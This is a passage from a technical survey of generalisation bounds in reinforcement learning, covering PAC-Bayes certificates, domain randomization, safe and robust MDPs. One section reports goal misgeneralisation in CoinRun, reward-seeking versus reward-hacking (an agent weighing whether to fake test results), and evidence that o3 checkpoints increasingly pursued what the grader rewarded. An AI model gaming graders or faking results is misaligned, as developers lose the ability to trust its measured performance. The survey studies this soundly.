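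The bonuses make the estimated values optimistic, so the chosen policy's estimated average is at least the true average of the best policy. If the chosen policy's true average is much lower than its estimate, it must visit states with large bonuses. Each visit reduces those bonuses, so this can happen in only a limited number of rounds, and a policy picked at random from the K policies is probably good.

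With probability at least 2/3, the output is ε-optimal in expectation if the number of environments is of order

ln N(Π) / ε².

Repeating the algorithm and keeping the best result raises the probability. The covering number N(Π) replaces the number of policies when Π is infinite. It is the size of the smallest set of policies such that every policy in Π has action probabilities within ε/(12H) of those of some member of the set. Its logarithm is roughly d for a smooth family with d parameters, and H·S·A for the set of all policies. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 requires about 10,000 environments for a family with 100 parameters, and about 40 million for the set of all policies on 1,000 states with 4 actions and a horizon of 100.

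This matches the supervised rate, but the algorithm has a separate cost in episodes. In each training environment it needs up to about

H²·S²·A / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. In the same example, that is 4 trillion per environment. The dependence on S also explains why the theorem does not contradict the exponential lower bound of Malik and colleagues, which concerns the same criterion. Their tree has exponentially many states, so OMERM could get by with a moderate number of environments there and still need exponentially many episodes.

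The theorem also leaves out the computation in step 3. Bellman backups find the best policy for one known environment. A policy that must take the same action in a given state across all environments is harder to optimise, because the best action in one state depends on which environments the policy handles well in other states. Ye and colleagues assume a planning routine that solves this problem, and suggest gradient descent as an alternative for parameterised policies.

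### What the average hides

A policy that is optimal in expectation can still perform badly in the environment where it is deployed. Ye and colleagues prove that for some collections of environments, a learner cannot avoid this without interacting with the target environment. Averaged over the environments, any policy it deploys falls short of each environment's best policy by at least a fixed amount ε₀ > 0. They construct environments whose best actions conflict, and in some discrete cases ε₀ is at least one half.

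In a simple case, there are M levers, only one of which gives a reward of 1, and the winning lever is different in each environment. If all M environments are equally likely, any policy earns 1/M on average, while a policy specialized for each environment would earn 1. The shortfall is 1 − 1/M, which is 0.5 with two levers and 0.99 with a hundred. Knowing the distribution over environments, D, does not reduce this shortfall.

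The two buildings are a milder case of the same problem: the best fixed policy averages 0.635, while the specialists average 0.752. Choosing between the routes at random does not help, since it averages between 0.6 and 0.635. The average shortfall comes entirely from the more dangerous building, where the best fixed policy scores 0.234 below the specialist.

A bound on average cost limits how common bad environments can be, but only loosely. If the average cost is at most 0.12, then at most 24% of environments can have a cost of 0.5 or more. A buyer learns little from this about any one building.

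A policy with memory can sometimes do better, because it may identify its environment during an episode and then behave like the specialist. Ye and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state and step, whereas Majumdar and colleagues also allow policies that use the whole history of sensor readings. Memory does not help in the corridor, where the first sign of danger may be the failure that ends the episode. If the robot can practise in the target for several episodes, it can learn which building it is in. Ye and colleagues also study how much earlier training helps with this.

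They conclude that when a large loss is unacceptable, finding a training environment close to the target is more important than training in a diverse set of environments. Finding one requires information about the target, which bounding the average was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How PAC-Bayes bounds work

The finite-class bound uses the same error margin for every policy and does not apply directly to infinite sets of policies, such as neural networks with continuous weights. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds remove both restrictions.

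Suppose that before seeing any training environment, a designer gives each policy a weight P₀(π), with the weights adding up to 1. The designer can then divide the permitted failure probability δ among the policies in proportion to their weights. The error allowed for policy π becomes

√( [ln(1/P₀(π)) + ln(2/δ)] / (2N) ).

Equal weights give the earlier bound of 0.094 for a million policies and 1,000 environments. A policy with a weight of 1/100 has a bound of 0.064. The weights represent a guess about which policies will do well, and a bad guess loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

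The other change is that the learner chooses a probability distribution P over policies instead of a single policy, and draws a policy from P whenever it has to act. P₀ is called the prior and P the posterior, although P need not come from Bayes' rule. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far P has moved from P₀:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π)·ln( P(π)/P₀(π) ).

Majumdar and colleagues write the bound in terms of cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every P satisfies

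C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ),

where C_S(P) is the average cost in the training environments and C_D(P) the average cost over D. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one fixed policy with measured cost ĉ and true cost c. Let kl(ĉ‖c) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities ĉ and c. Over random draws of at least 8 training environments, the quantity exp(N·kl(ĉ‖c)) has a mean of at most 2√N.
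2. Now average this quantity over policies drawn from P₀. Since P₀ does not depend on the training environments, the mean is still at most 2√N. By Markov's inequality, the average exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ.
3. For any function f of the policy, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under P₀. Setting f = N·kl(ĉ‖c) shows that the average of kl(ĉ‖c) under P is at most [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N. This holds for all P at once, so the learner may choose P after looking at the training results.
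4. Averaging the costs over P first can only reduce the divergence, so kl(C_S(P)‖C_D(P)) obeys the same limit. Two probabilities whose divergence is at most x differ by at most √(x/2), which gives the bound above.

With a million policies of equal prior probability, 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, putting all of P on one policy bounds the gap at 0.102, slightly worse than the finite-class bound. Spreading P evenly over 1,000 policies lowers the bound to 0.084, and spreading it over half a million lowers it to 0.063. A learner therefore gets a tighter bound by keeping many policies that perform about equally well. If the policy's weights are continuous, P has to be spread out, because a single point has prior probability zero and therefore infinite divergence from the prior. P is usually a normal distribution centered on the trained weights.

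Solving the inequality in step 4 numerically, without the square-root approximation, gives a tighter bound when costs are low. For example, if the measured cost is 0.08 and the divergence is at most 0.01, the upper bound on the true cost is 0.151 with the square-root approximation and 0.124 with the numerical solution.

### Computed guarantees for robots

A certificate is the value of such a bound for a particular trained policy. Majumdar and colleagues trained policies by minimising the bound itself, whose KL divergence term penalised moving too far from the prior. They then compared the certificates with estimates from 100,000 new environments.

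In the main test, a simulated ground vehicle had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using distances measured along 20 rays. The loss was 1 if the vehicle collided within 100 steps and 0 otherwise. Training produced a probability distribution over 50 simple steering rules, with equal prior weights and δ = 0.01.

| Training environments | Certified collision rate, at most | Estimated true collision rate |
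|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

These bounds are informative. With 100 environments, the finite-class formula would add 0.21 to the measured collision rate, and that addition alone exceeds the certified rate. The extra training environments hardly improved the driving, but they brought the certified rate much closer to the true rate.

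Fifty steering rules are a small class, however. When Majumdar and colleagues instead let the learner adjust ten parameters freely, again with 100 environments, the estimated success rate rose from 91.3% to 92.5%, but the certified rate fell from 82.2% to 77.6%.

They also trained a robot arm to grasp objects from depth images. With 2,000 training objects, the certified success rate on new objects was 70.6%. Most of the neural network was pretrained on photographs, and the learner chose a distribution only over the weights of the last three layers. This reuse is valid because the prior may depend on anything except the training objects.

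A third test used a small drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, it had a certified collision-free flight rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights in a real netted area. The real flights are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover them, because it applies only to new environments drawn from the simulator's distribution. Succeeding in 18 of 20 flights is also compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

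Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to a changed distribution D′ if someone can limit its divergence from D. If KL(D′‖D) ≤ B, the average cost in the new environments, c′, satisfies

kl(c′‖c) ≤ B,

where c is the average cost over D. In an experiment, the obstacles in the test environments were larger on average than those in training, with B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the certified success rate was 80.3% and the estimated true rate 91.8%. For the original distribution, the corresponding figures were 93.0% and 94.6%.

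More training environments cannot remove most of this difference. With a true collision rate of 0.056 over D, even a perfect estimate would leave a bound of about 0.17 over D′. The bound covers every distribution within the limit, including some that favour exactly the environments where the policy collides and many that would never occur in practice. The designers knew B here because they had chosen both distributions, but a company would have to obtain it from another source.

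### New episodes in the same environment

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for a single MDP. It limits the gap between a policy's measured return and its expected return in new episodes of the same environment. The theorem includes no distribution over environments, so it does not bound performance in new ones.

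With T episodes of H steps and rewards of up to R, the true average return is at least the estimate minus

√( R²(1−γ²ᴴ) / (T(1−γ²)) · τ · (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the distribution of states hardly depends on the starting state. It appears because successive states are correlated, so a thousand steps of one episode contain less information than a thousand independent observations. The rest of the expression comes from limiting how much a single step can change the average return. A reward at step h has weight γʰ⁻¹/T, and the squares of these weights sum to at most 1/(T(1−γ²)).

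Earlier bounds for this setting were derived from the errors in the Bellman backups, and the amount of data they required grew as 1/(1−γ)⁴. Zitouni and colleagues reduce this to 1/(1−γ) for a given mixing time τ, so with γ = 0.99 the factor falls from 100 million to 100. A simpler method avoids the mixing time by treating each whole episode as one independent data point, as in the reduction for environments. For the same γ, that method gives a similar or better bound once τ exceeds about 100, so the new theorem is mainly useful when the agent's starting point soon stops mattering.

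Their algorithm, PB-SAC, adds the bound to soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control. Every 20,000 steps, it collects fresh episodes, recomputes the certificate and adjusts the distribution over policies. In four simulated locomotion tasks, its returns were competitive with those of soft actor-critic, and the certificates generally tightened during training. τ is unknown for these tasks, so the algorithm estimates it from how quickly correlations between rewards fade. If the estimate is too low, the certificate may be wrong. Zitouni and colleagues therefore keep the highest estimate so far, and found that certificates remained informative even when they set τ well above its likely value.

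A certificate of this kind gives no protection if deployment changes the environment, although Zitouni and colleagues call their aim "deployment safety". A robot could have an almost exact certificate of 0.905 for the corridor in the source building and still earn 0.366 in the target.

### Language models trained on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer to a problem is correct. Each prompt can be treated as an environment, so the reduction applies. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the first useful bounds for such training in models with billions of parameters.

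A difficulty is that the model samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model. At each step, the model scores every possible next token. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each score and picking the token with the highest total. The answer is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model. Neither the prompt nor the noise depends on the weights, so both can serve as data.

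Let m be the number of training prompts, n the number of answers sampled per prompt, and C the size in bits of the compressed change that training made to the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average reward is at least the measured average minus

(1 + 1/√n) · √( [C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m) ).

This is the weighted bound from the start of the PAC-Bayes argument. A change that takes C bits to describe has a prior weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P₀) is about C·ln 2. The number of parameters in the original model does not affect the bound, because that model was fixed before the training prompts were drawn.

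The bound is therefore useful only if the change can be compressed to few bits. With 456,285 prompts and 64 answers per prompt, a change of 6,400 bits (less than a kilobyte) gives a penalty of about 0.08. A change 15,000 times as large would give a penalty of almost 10, and the bound would guarantee nothing because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

Training such a small change directly worked poorly. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a "teacher" in the ordinary way, with no tight limit on the size of the change. They then trained a "student", which had very few adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher's choice of tokens on the student's own answers, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The theorem allows any training method because it depends only on the final model and the prior. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its change was on average 14,796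 times more compressible. Without the imitation step, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

The experiments used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B in four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. Each domain had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training prompts. The certified accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. So in every domain, at least part of the improvement must carry over to new problems from the same source. The database task had the smallest total loss from compression and statistical uncertainty, 8%, partly because it had the most data.

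An ordinary test on new problems would give a tighter guarantee. If a developer sets aside 4,096 problems and uses them only once, Hoeffding's inequality gives the accuracy to within about 0.02 at the same confidence level, for a model of any size and without compression. The training-set bound, however, leaves every problem available for training. It also helps explain why the model generalises, since a change of less than about a kilobyte cannot store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems.

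The theorem also covers tasks with several turns. If the environment is deterministic, such as a fixed database that the model may query up to five times, the whole exchange is still a function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the bound does not change. If the environment responds at random, the noise can include that randomness, provided it also comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude live online tools and environments whose transitions change between training and deployment, as they do in the original move from one building to another.

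Zhu and colleagues offer a bound for a different distribution of prompts only if the developer has labelled examples from it. If those examples played no part in choosing the model, the compression term disappears and the uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. This is in effect the same as the held-out test. They also note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this much without losing performance.

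### The same return from a different goal

All these certificates bound a return, and two policies with very different aims can have the same return in every training environment. For example, in the platform game CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin, which in the usual version is always at the right-hand end of a computer-generated level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

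Training on more levels of the original kind would not have helped, because running to the right and going for the coin earn the same reward in all of them. Any bound that depends only on the return is therefore the same for both. The extension to a changed distribution does not help either, because levels with the coin elsewhere have probability zero under D, which makes KL(D′‖D) infinite.

Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere makes the divergence finite but may barely change average performance. If these make up 2% of levels, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 on average, which is less than the gap between certificate and estimate in most of the experiments above. These levels may still strongly affect what the agent learns, because ignoring the coin can reduce its reward in them.

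When two behaviours are equally successful, the course of training determines which one an agent acquires. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple model of this for GRPO, a common training method. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight in proportion to f·A, where f is the fraction of attempts in which it occurs and A is its average advantage over other attempts. According to the report, f and A together predicted changes in behaviour better than f alone.

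By this formula, when two behaviours score equally, the more common one grows faster. Suppose an untrained agent runs to the right in 30% of its attempts, heads for the coin in 10%, and fails in the rest. If both behaviours always succeed, they earn the same reward and have the same advantage, but running to the right gains three times as much log-weight per batch, so its early lead grows.

A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to its correlation with reproductive success, here replaced by reward. The experiment tracked 15 features of a language model's internal activity during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and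 those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after about three to five steps, although accuracy continued to improve. The initial correlations were therefore informative only about early training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. Variety in training environments may be one such pressure, because a strategy that works in all of a hundred environments is reinforced more often than a trick that works in only one.

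One such general strategy is to work out what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A programming agent might consider faking its test results, decide that the grader would probably notice, and write correct code instead. This agent seeks reward without hacking it, and gets the same score as an agent that simply did the task.

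This complicates the advice to train in as many environments as possible. More environments tighten every bound on average performance, and varied levels can rule out narrow mistakes such as ignoring the coin. But the same variety may favour reward-seeking, which cannot be detected from returns measured by the same grader. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is initially very rare, if training is diverse enough, though more diversity is needed the rarer it is at the start.

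The evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in more than the variety of their training, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether variety caused the effect in o3.

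## Bounds for a target that is unknown during training

A bound on average performance requires a sample of environments from the same distribution as the target. Engineers who prepare a robot for one particular building may have no such sample. They may know only a range, for instance that the chance of failure per step lies between 0.001 and 0.01. The target then belongs to a known set of environments, and the engineers can simulate any of them, but they do not know which one is the target.

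### The average and the worst case

Suppose the set contains only the two buildings of the running example. One aim is to maximise the average value over both, which favours the corridor if the buildings are equally likely. Another is to maximise the lower of the two values, which favours the detour.

| | Safer building | More dangerous building | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the corridor | 0.905 | 0.366 | 0.635 | 0.366 |
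| Value of the detour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from taking the corridor | 0 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.234 |
| Loss from taking the detour | 0.305 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.305 |

A robot trained for the average loses 0.234 if the building turns out to be the more dangerous one, while a robot trained for the worst case loses 0.305 if it turns out to be the safer one. Training for the average leads the robot to take the corridor as long as the engineers give the safer building a probability above 0.434. Training for the worst case does not use these probabilities, so the robot would take the detour even if the dangerous building had one chance in a million.

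The engineers could instead minimize the largest loss. By this standard the corridor is better than the detour, and a random choice between them is better than either. A robot that takes the corridor with probability 0.566 has an expected loss of 0.132 in both buildings.

### Domain randomization as a latent MDP

Robot engineers often use domain randomization to train policies for average performance across simulated environments. The simulator draws new values for physical parameters such as friction or mass at the start of each training episode. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models this as a latent MDP, a contextual MDP whose context the agent cannot see.

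Chen and colleagues assume that all M simulators are equally likely and that one of them matches the real environment exactly. They also assume that training finds π_DR, the policy with the highest average value across the simulators among all policies that may use the whole history of states and actions. Although π_DR is chosen for its average value, their theorems bound its loss in the real environment whichever simulator matches it.

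The proof gets from the average to a single environment by comparing π_DR with a base policy that loses at most C in every simulator.

1. The base policy's losses in the M simulators add up to at most M·C.
2. π_DR has the highest average value, so its losses add up to no more than that.
3. None of its losses is negative, so the loss in any one simulator is at most M·C.

For the two buildings, the random choice between routes can serve as the base policy. It has C = 0.132, so the argument limits the loss of π_DR to about 0.26. The actual loss is 0.234, close to this bound, so the factor M reflects a real effect. A policy trained for average performance may do poorly in one environment in order to do better in the others.

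The base policy is needed only for the proof, so nobody has to run it. Any policy that does well in every simulator gives a bound for domain randomization.

### Memory and a way back

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips in the same building, and a technician carries it back to the start after each one, successful or not. Without memory, the robot has to choose its route in the same way on every trip. It loses 234 in the dangerous building if it always takes the corridor, 305 in the safer building if it always takes the detour, and 132 in either building if it uses the best random choice.

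A robot with memory can start with 20 trial trips through the corridor, as in the earlier example of regret, and keep using the corridor only if it arrives on at least 13 of them. Its regret is about 7 in the dangerous building, including the effect of a 1% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion, and about 0.1 in the safer building. With this as the base policy, the policy produced by domain randomization has a regret of at most about 14 over the 1,000 trips in either building.

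This is why Chen and colleagues consider policies that use the whole history. They point out that a policy without memory cannot identify its environment, so in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Engineers who apply domain randomization often give the policy memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Memory does not help in the original corridor, and the theorems exclude such cases by assuming that every simulator has a diameter of at most D. With the right policy, the agent can then get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The original corridor has an infinite diameter because no policy leads out of the failure state, but adding the technician makes the diameter finite.

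Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can be proportional to H. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors and cannot go back. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a room that gives no reward, and the two simulators differ in which door is which. Any policy loses at least about H/2 in one of the simulators. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural for robotics and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can return to an earlier position in constant time, but the assumption is less natural for a robot that can fall down stairs.

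### How large the loss can be

With rewards of up to 1 per step, no policy can lose more than H over an episode of H steps. Chen and colleagues obtain the following bounds, given here without constant factors.

| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| M simulators, each pair differing by at least δ somewhere | at most D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| Any M simulators | at most D·√(M³·H·log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many simulators | at most D·√(dₑ·H·log(H·N)) / ν + L·ε |
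| Lower bound for every policy | at least √(D·M·H) on some set of M simulators |

In the first case, each pair of simulators has at least one state and action where their next-state distributions differ by at least δ in L1 distance. The base policy visits these states, rules out simulators that do not fit what it observes, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. A wrong conclusion could reduce the total reward by up to H, so its probability must be at most about 1/(MH). The number of observations this takes grows only logarithmically with H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the calculation and reduced the dependence on the horizon from log³H to log H.

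If some simulators are almost alike, the agent may never find out which one it is in. For this case, Chen and colleagues use a learning algorithm that explores optimistically as their base policy and show that its loss is at most its regret over H steps plus D. A rough calculation explains the √H. Within H steps, an agent cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√H. If it guesses wrong, it loses about 1/√H per step, or about √H in total. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the horizon grows.

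The lower bound shows that no policy can improve on √H in general, with or without domain randomization. It applies to sets of at least 100 simulators and to horizons of at least D·M steps. The upper and lower bounds have the same dependence on H but differ by a factor of about M·√D.

The upper bounds are weak for realistic horizons. With ten simulators and a diameter of ten steps, the general bound falls below H only after about 1.7 million steps, ignoring constants. At 100 steps per second, that is nearly five hours of continuous operation. The bound for separated simulators can be even weaker. In the two buildings, δ is 0.018, so 1/δ⁴ is about 9.5 million, although 20 trips are usually enough to tell the buildings apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and δ may not be tight.

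Physical parameters usually vary continuously, so the set of simulators is infinite and the probability of drawing exactly the right one is zero. The third bound therefore uses ν, the probability that randomization draws a simulator within distance ε of the real environment. L limits how fast the value of π_DR changes with that distance, and dₑ and N measure how complex the set of simulators is.

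The division by ν is a reason to avoid very wide randomization. If five parameters each have to lie within a particular tenth of their range, ν is 1/100,000, and the first term of the bound is 100,000 times as large as it would be with ν close to 1. But if the ranges are too narrow, they may not include the real environment. Chen and colleagues also prove that without the smoothness condition, the loss can be proportional to H, even if the transition probabilities have a simple linear structure.

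### Uncertainty as partial observability

In domain randomization, engineers deliberately create uncertainty about the environment. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the same uncertainty arises whenever an agent trains in a limited number of environments, because several environments are still consistent with what it has seen. The best policy under this uncertainty is the best policy for a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose hidden part is the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. It is partially observable even if the agent sees the full state in every environment.

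One of their examples is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the memorised answer at once. For a new picture, suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to a shirt and 30% to a coat, and has up to 20 guesses.

| Policy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
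|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 6 |
| Toss a coin before every guess | 1 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat" | 0.3 |

Ordinary training tends to produce the first policy, which repeats its answer, because nothing in the training pictures rewards changing it. Repeating an answer can be worse than guessing at random even when the answer is very likely to be right. With up to 1,000 guesses, a policy that repeats an answer with a 99% chance of being right makes 10 wrong guesses on average, while a policy that tosses a coin for each guess makes 1. Ghosh and colleagues prove in general that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still have a lower average value than acting at random.

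This helps explain why agents with perfect scores on the training levels of a game may get stuck on new ones. Domain randomization with memory would be the right response if engineers could sample from all the environments that remain possible, but they have only a fixed set of training levels. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the uncertainty by training several policies on different subsets of the levels and combining them. This improved results on new levels in the Procgen games.

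### Fitting the randomization to real data

Engineers may have some recorded data from the target, even if they cannot train there. Offline domain randomization uses these records to choose the distribution of simulators. Fickinger and colleagues consider a normal distribution over the physical parameters ξ, with mean μ and covariance Σ. They choose μ and Σ to maximise

Σᵢ log E[P_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

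where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and the expectation over the parameters. The policy then trains on simulators from the fitted distribution.

Their main theorems show that this estimate is consistent, meaning that μ approaches the true parameters and Σ approaches zero as the number of independent transitions grows. The basic version shows that large errors become less and less likely. It requires, among other conditions, that only the true parameters explain the real transition probabilities. Another version adds a smoothness condition and shows that the estimates converge with probability 1.

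Consistency improves the bounds of Chen and colleagues. With M equally likely simulators, the loss is at most M times that of the base policy. If the fitted distribution gives the true simulator a probability of at least α, the factor M becomes 1/α. With enough data, α can be one half, so the factor is 2 for any M. The bounds' dependence on M then falls from M³ to M² for separated simulators and from √(M³) to √M in general.

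What consistency does not provide is a limit on the loss for a given dataset. The theorem guarantees that α will exceed one half from some number of transitions onwards, but does not say what that number is. Fickinger and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if none of the simulators is exactly right:

loss in the target ≤ loss in the fitted model + 2H²·Δ.

Δ is the largest total variation distance between the fitted transition probabilities and the real ones. The paper's theorem states the factor as 4, but the proof gives 2. The second term is the simulation lemma's bound for rewards of up to 1 per step. With a horizon of 100, this term is below 1 only if Δ is below 0.00005. No theorem in the paper gives the rate at which Δ shrinks.

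The bound also concerns a kind of training that differs slightly from domain randomization. The fitted model averages the transition probabilities at every step, whereas domain randomization keeps one simulator for a whole episode. For an even mix of the two buildings, the fitted model has a failure probability of 0.0055 per step, so the corridor is worth 0.576 and the robot takes the detour. If each episode instead takes place in one of the two buildings, the corridor is worth 0.635 on average, and the robot takes it.

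The condition of a unique explanation is strict, and the corridor violates it. A real building with a failure probability of 0.0055 produces the same single-step data as the mix of the two. More generally, any distribution of failure probabilities with a mean of 0.0055 fits these data equally well, so more data would not narrow the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that without the condition the estimate still approaches the set of distributions that best explain the data, but this set can be large. If the records come from a robot that always took the detour, the set includes every possible failure probability for the corridor.

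In practice, the fitted distribution can also become narrow while its centre is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore added a bonus for wider distributions to DROPO, an existing method of this kind. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the bonus reduced the overall error in the estimated masses from 6.2 to 1.4 kilograms with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.4 to 2.3 with 40. They did not compare the resulting policies.

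### Limits that the robot must not exceed

Training for the average is riskier if the robot has to respect a safety limit. Suppose at most 40% of trips may fail in the two buildings. On average, 36.5% of trips through the corridor fail, so the corridor meets the limit in training, but in the dangerous building 63.4% of them fail.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows by counterexample that the problem can remain even if all the simulators are close to reality. The agent chooses once between two actions and then stays in one of two states forever. The first state has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 per step, and the second has neither.

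| | Chance of the first state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| Action 2 | ½ | ½ + ε |

The budget for the total discounted cost is (½ + ε)·γ/(1−γ). In every simulator, action 1 uses exactly this budget and earns more reward, so domain randomization chooses it. In reality, action 1 exceeds the budget, while action 2 would not. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the budget is 4.95 and the real cost of action 1 is 5.4.

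The excess shrinks along with ε, as the simulation lemma would suggest. But a policy that spends the whole budget in simulation has no margin left, and then any underestimate of the cost breaks the limit. As and colleagues therefore add a margin. They prove that the real cost of a policy is at most its average cost in simulation plus

γL/(1−γ) · (average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states),

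where L limits how much the expected future cost can change with the state. If training adds a penalty of at least this size to the cost and still finds a policy within the budget, that policy is also within the budget in reality.

Calculating this penalty requires data from the real environment. The practical algorithm, SPiDR, instead measures how much the next states from several randomized simulators vary and multiplies the result by a constant λ. The guarantee still holds if λ is large enough and the real environment is close to the average simulator. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions may match and still be wrong.

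As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within them. On the race car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the domain-randomized policy often drove too fast and overshot the target. These comparisons used policies without memory, with only five trials on the car and ten on the robot. The trials show that the problem in the counterexample occurs in practice, but there are too few to estimate how often SPiDR would fail.

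### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP makes the worst case the explicit aim. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒰 of possible environments, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value in the worst of them:

max over π of min over M in 𝒰 of V(π, M).

If the real environment belongs to 𝒰, the policy earns at least this amount there. For the two buildings the guaranteed value is 0.6.

Checking every environment in a large set is impractical. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui in work from the same year showed that a modified Bellman backup can solve the problem for certain sets:

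Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the minimum is over all the distributions of the next state that 𝒰 allows for that state and action. The agent plans as if an opponent chose the least favourable distribution at every step.

The calculation is correct if the set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. Suppose the engineers know that at most 10 of the corridor's 100 steps have a failure probability of 0.01 and that the rest have 0.001, but not which ones. In the worst case the corridor is worth 0.827, far more than the detour. A rectangular set has to allow a failure probability of 0.01 at every step, which lowers the robust value to 0.366. The robot then takes the detour, although the corridor is better even in the true worst case. Wiesemann,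 Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is computationally intractable for general sets without this kind of structure, so some of this caution is necessary for an efficient algorithm.

A common choice of set allows, at every state and action, all next-state distributions within a total variation distance σ of those in a nominal environment, such as a simulator. The opponent's best move is to shift a probability of σ from the best next states to the worst one. With the safer building as the nominal environment and σ = 0.009, the corridor is worth 0.366. But the opponent can now interfere with the detour too. If the detour also takes 100 steps, its value falls from 0.6 to 0.243, so a robot that trains for the worst case takes the corridor. A designer who knows that the detour is safe has to choose a set that doesn't let the opponent interfere with it.

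Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied how many samples from the nominal environment an agent needs to come within ε of the best worst-case value. For total variation sets the answer is of order

S·A / ((1−γ)² · max{1−γ, σ} · ε²),

up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound. This is never more than the S·A/((1−γ)³ε²) of an ordinary MDP, and it is less if σ exceeds 1−γ. In the earlier example where ordinary learning takes about 4 billion samples, robust learning with σ = 0.1 takes about 400 million. The reason is that the opponent can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step. An advantage therefore lasts only about 1/σ steps, and the values of different states cannot be far apart.

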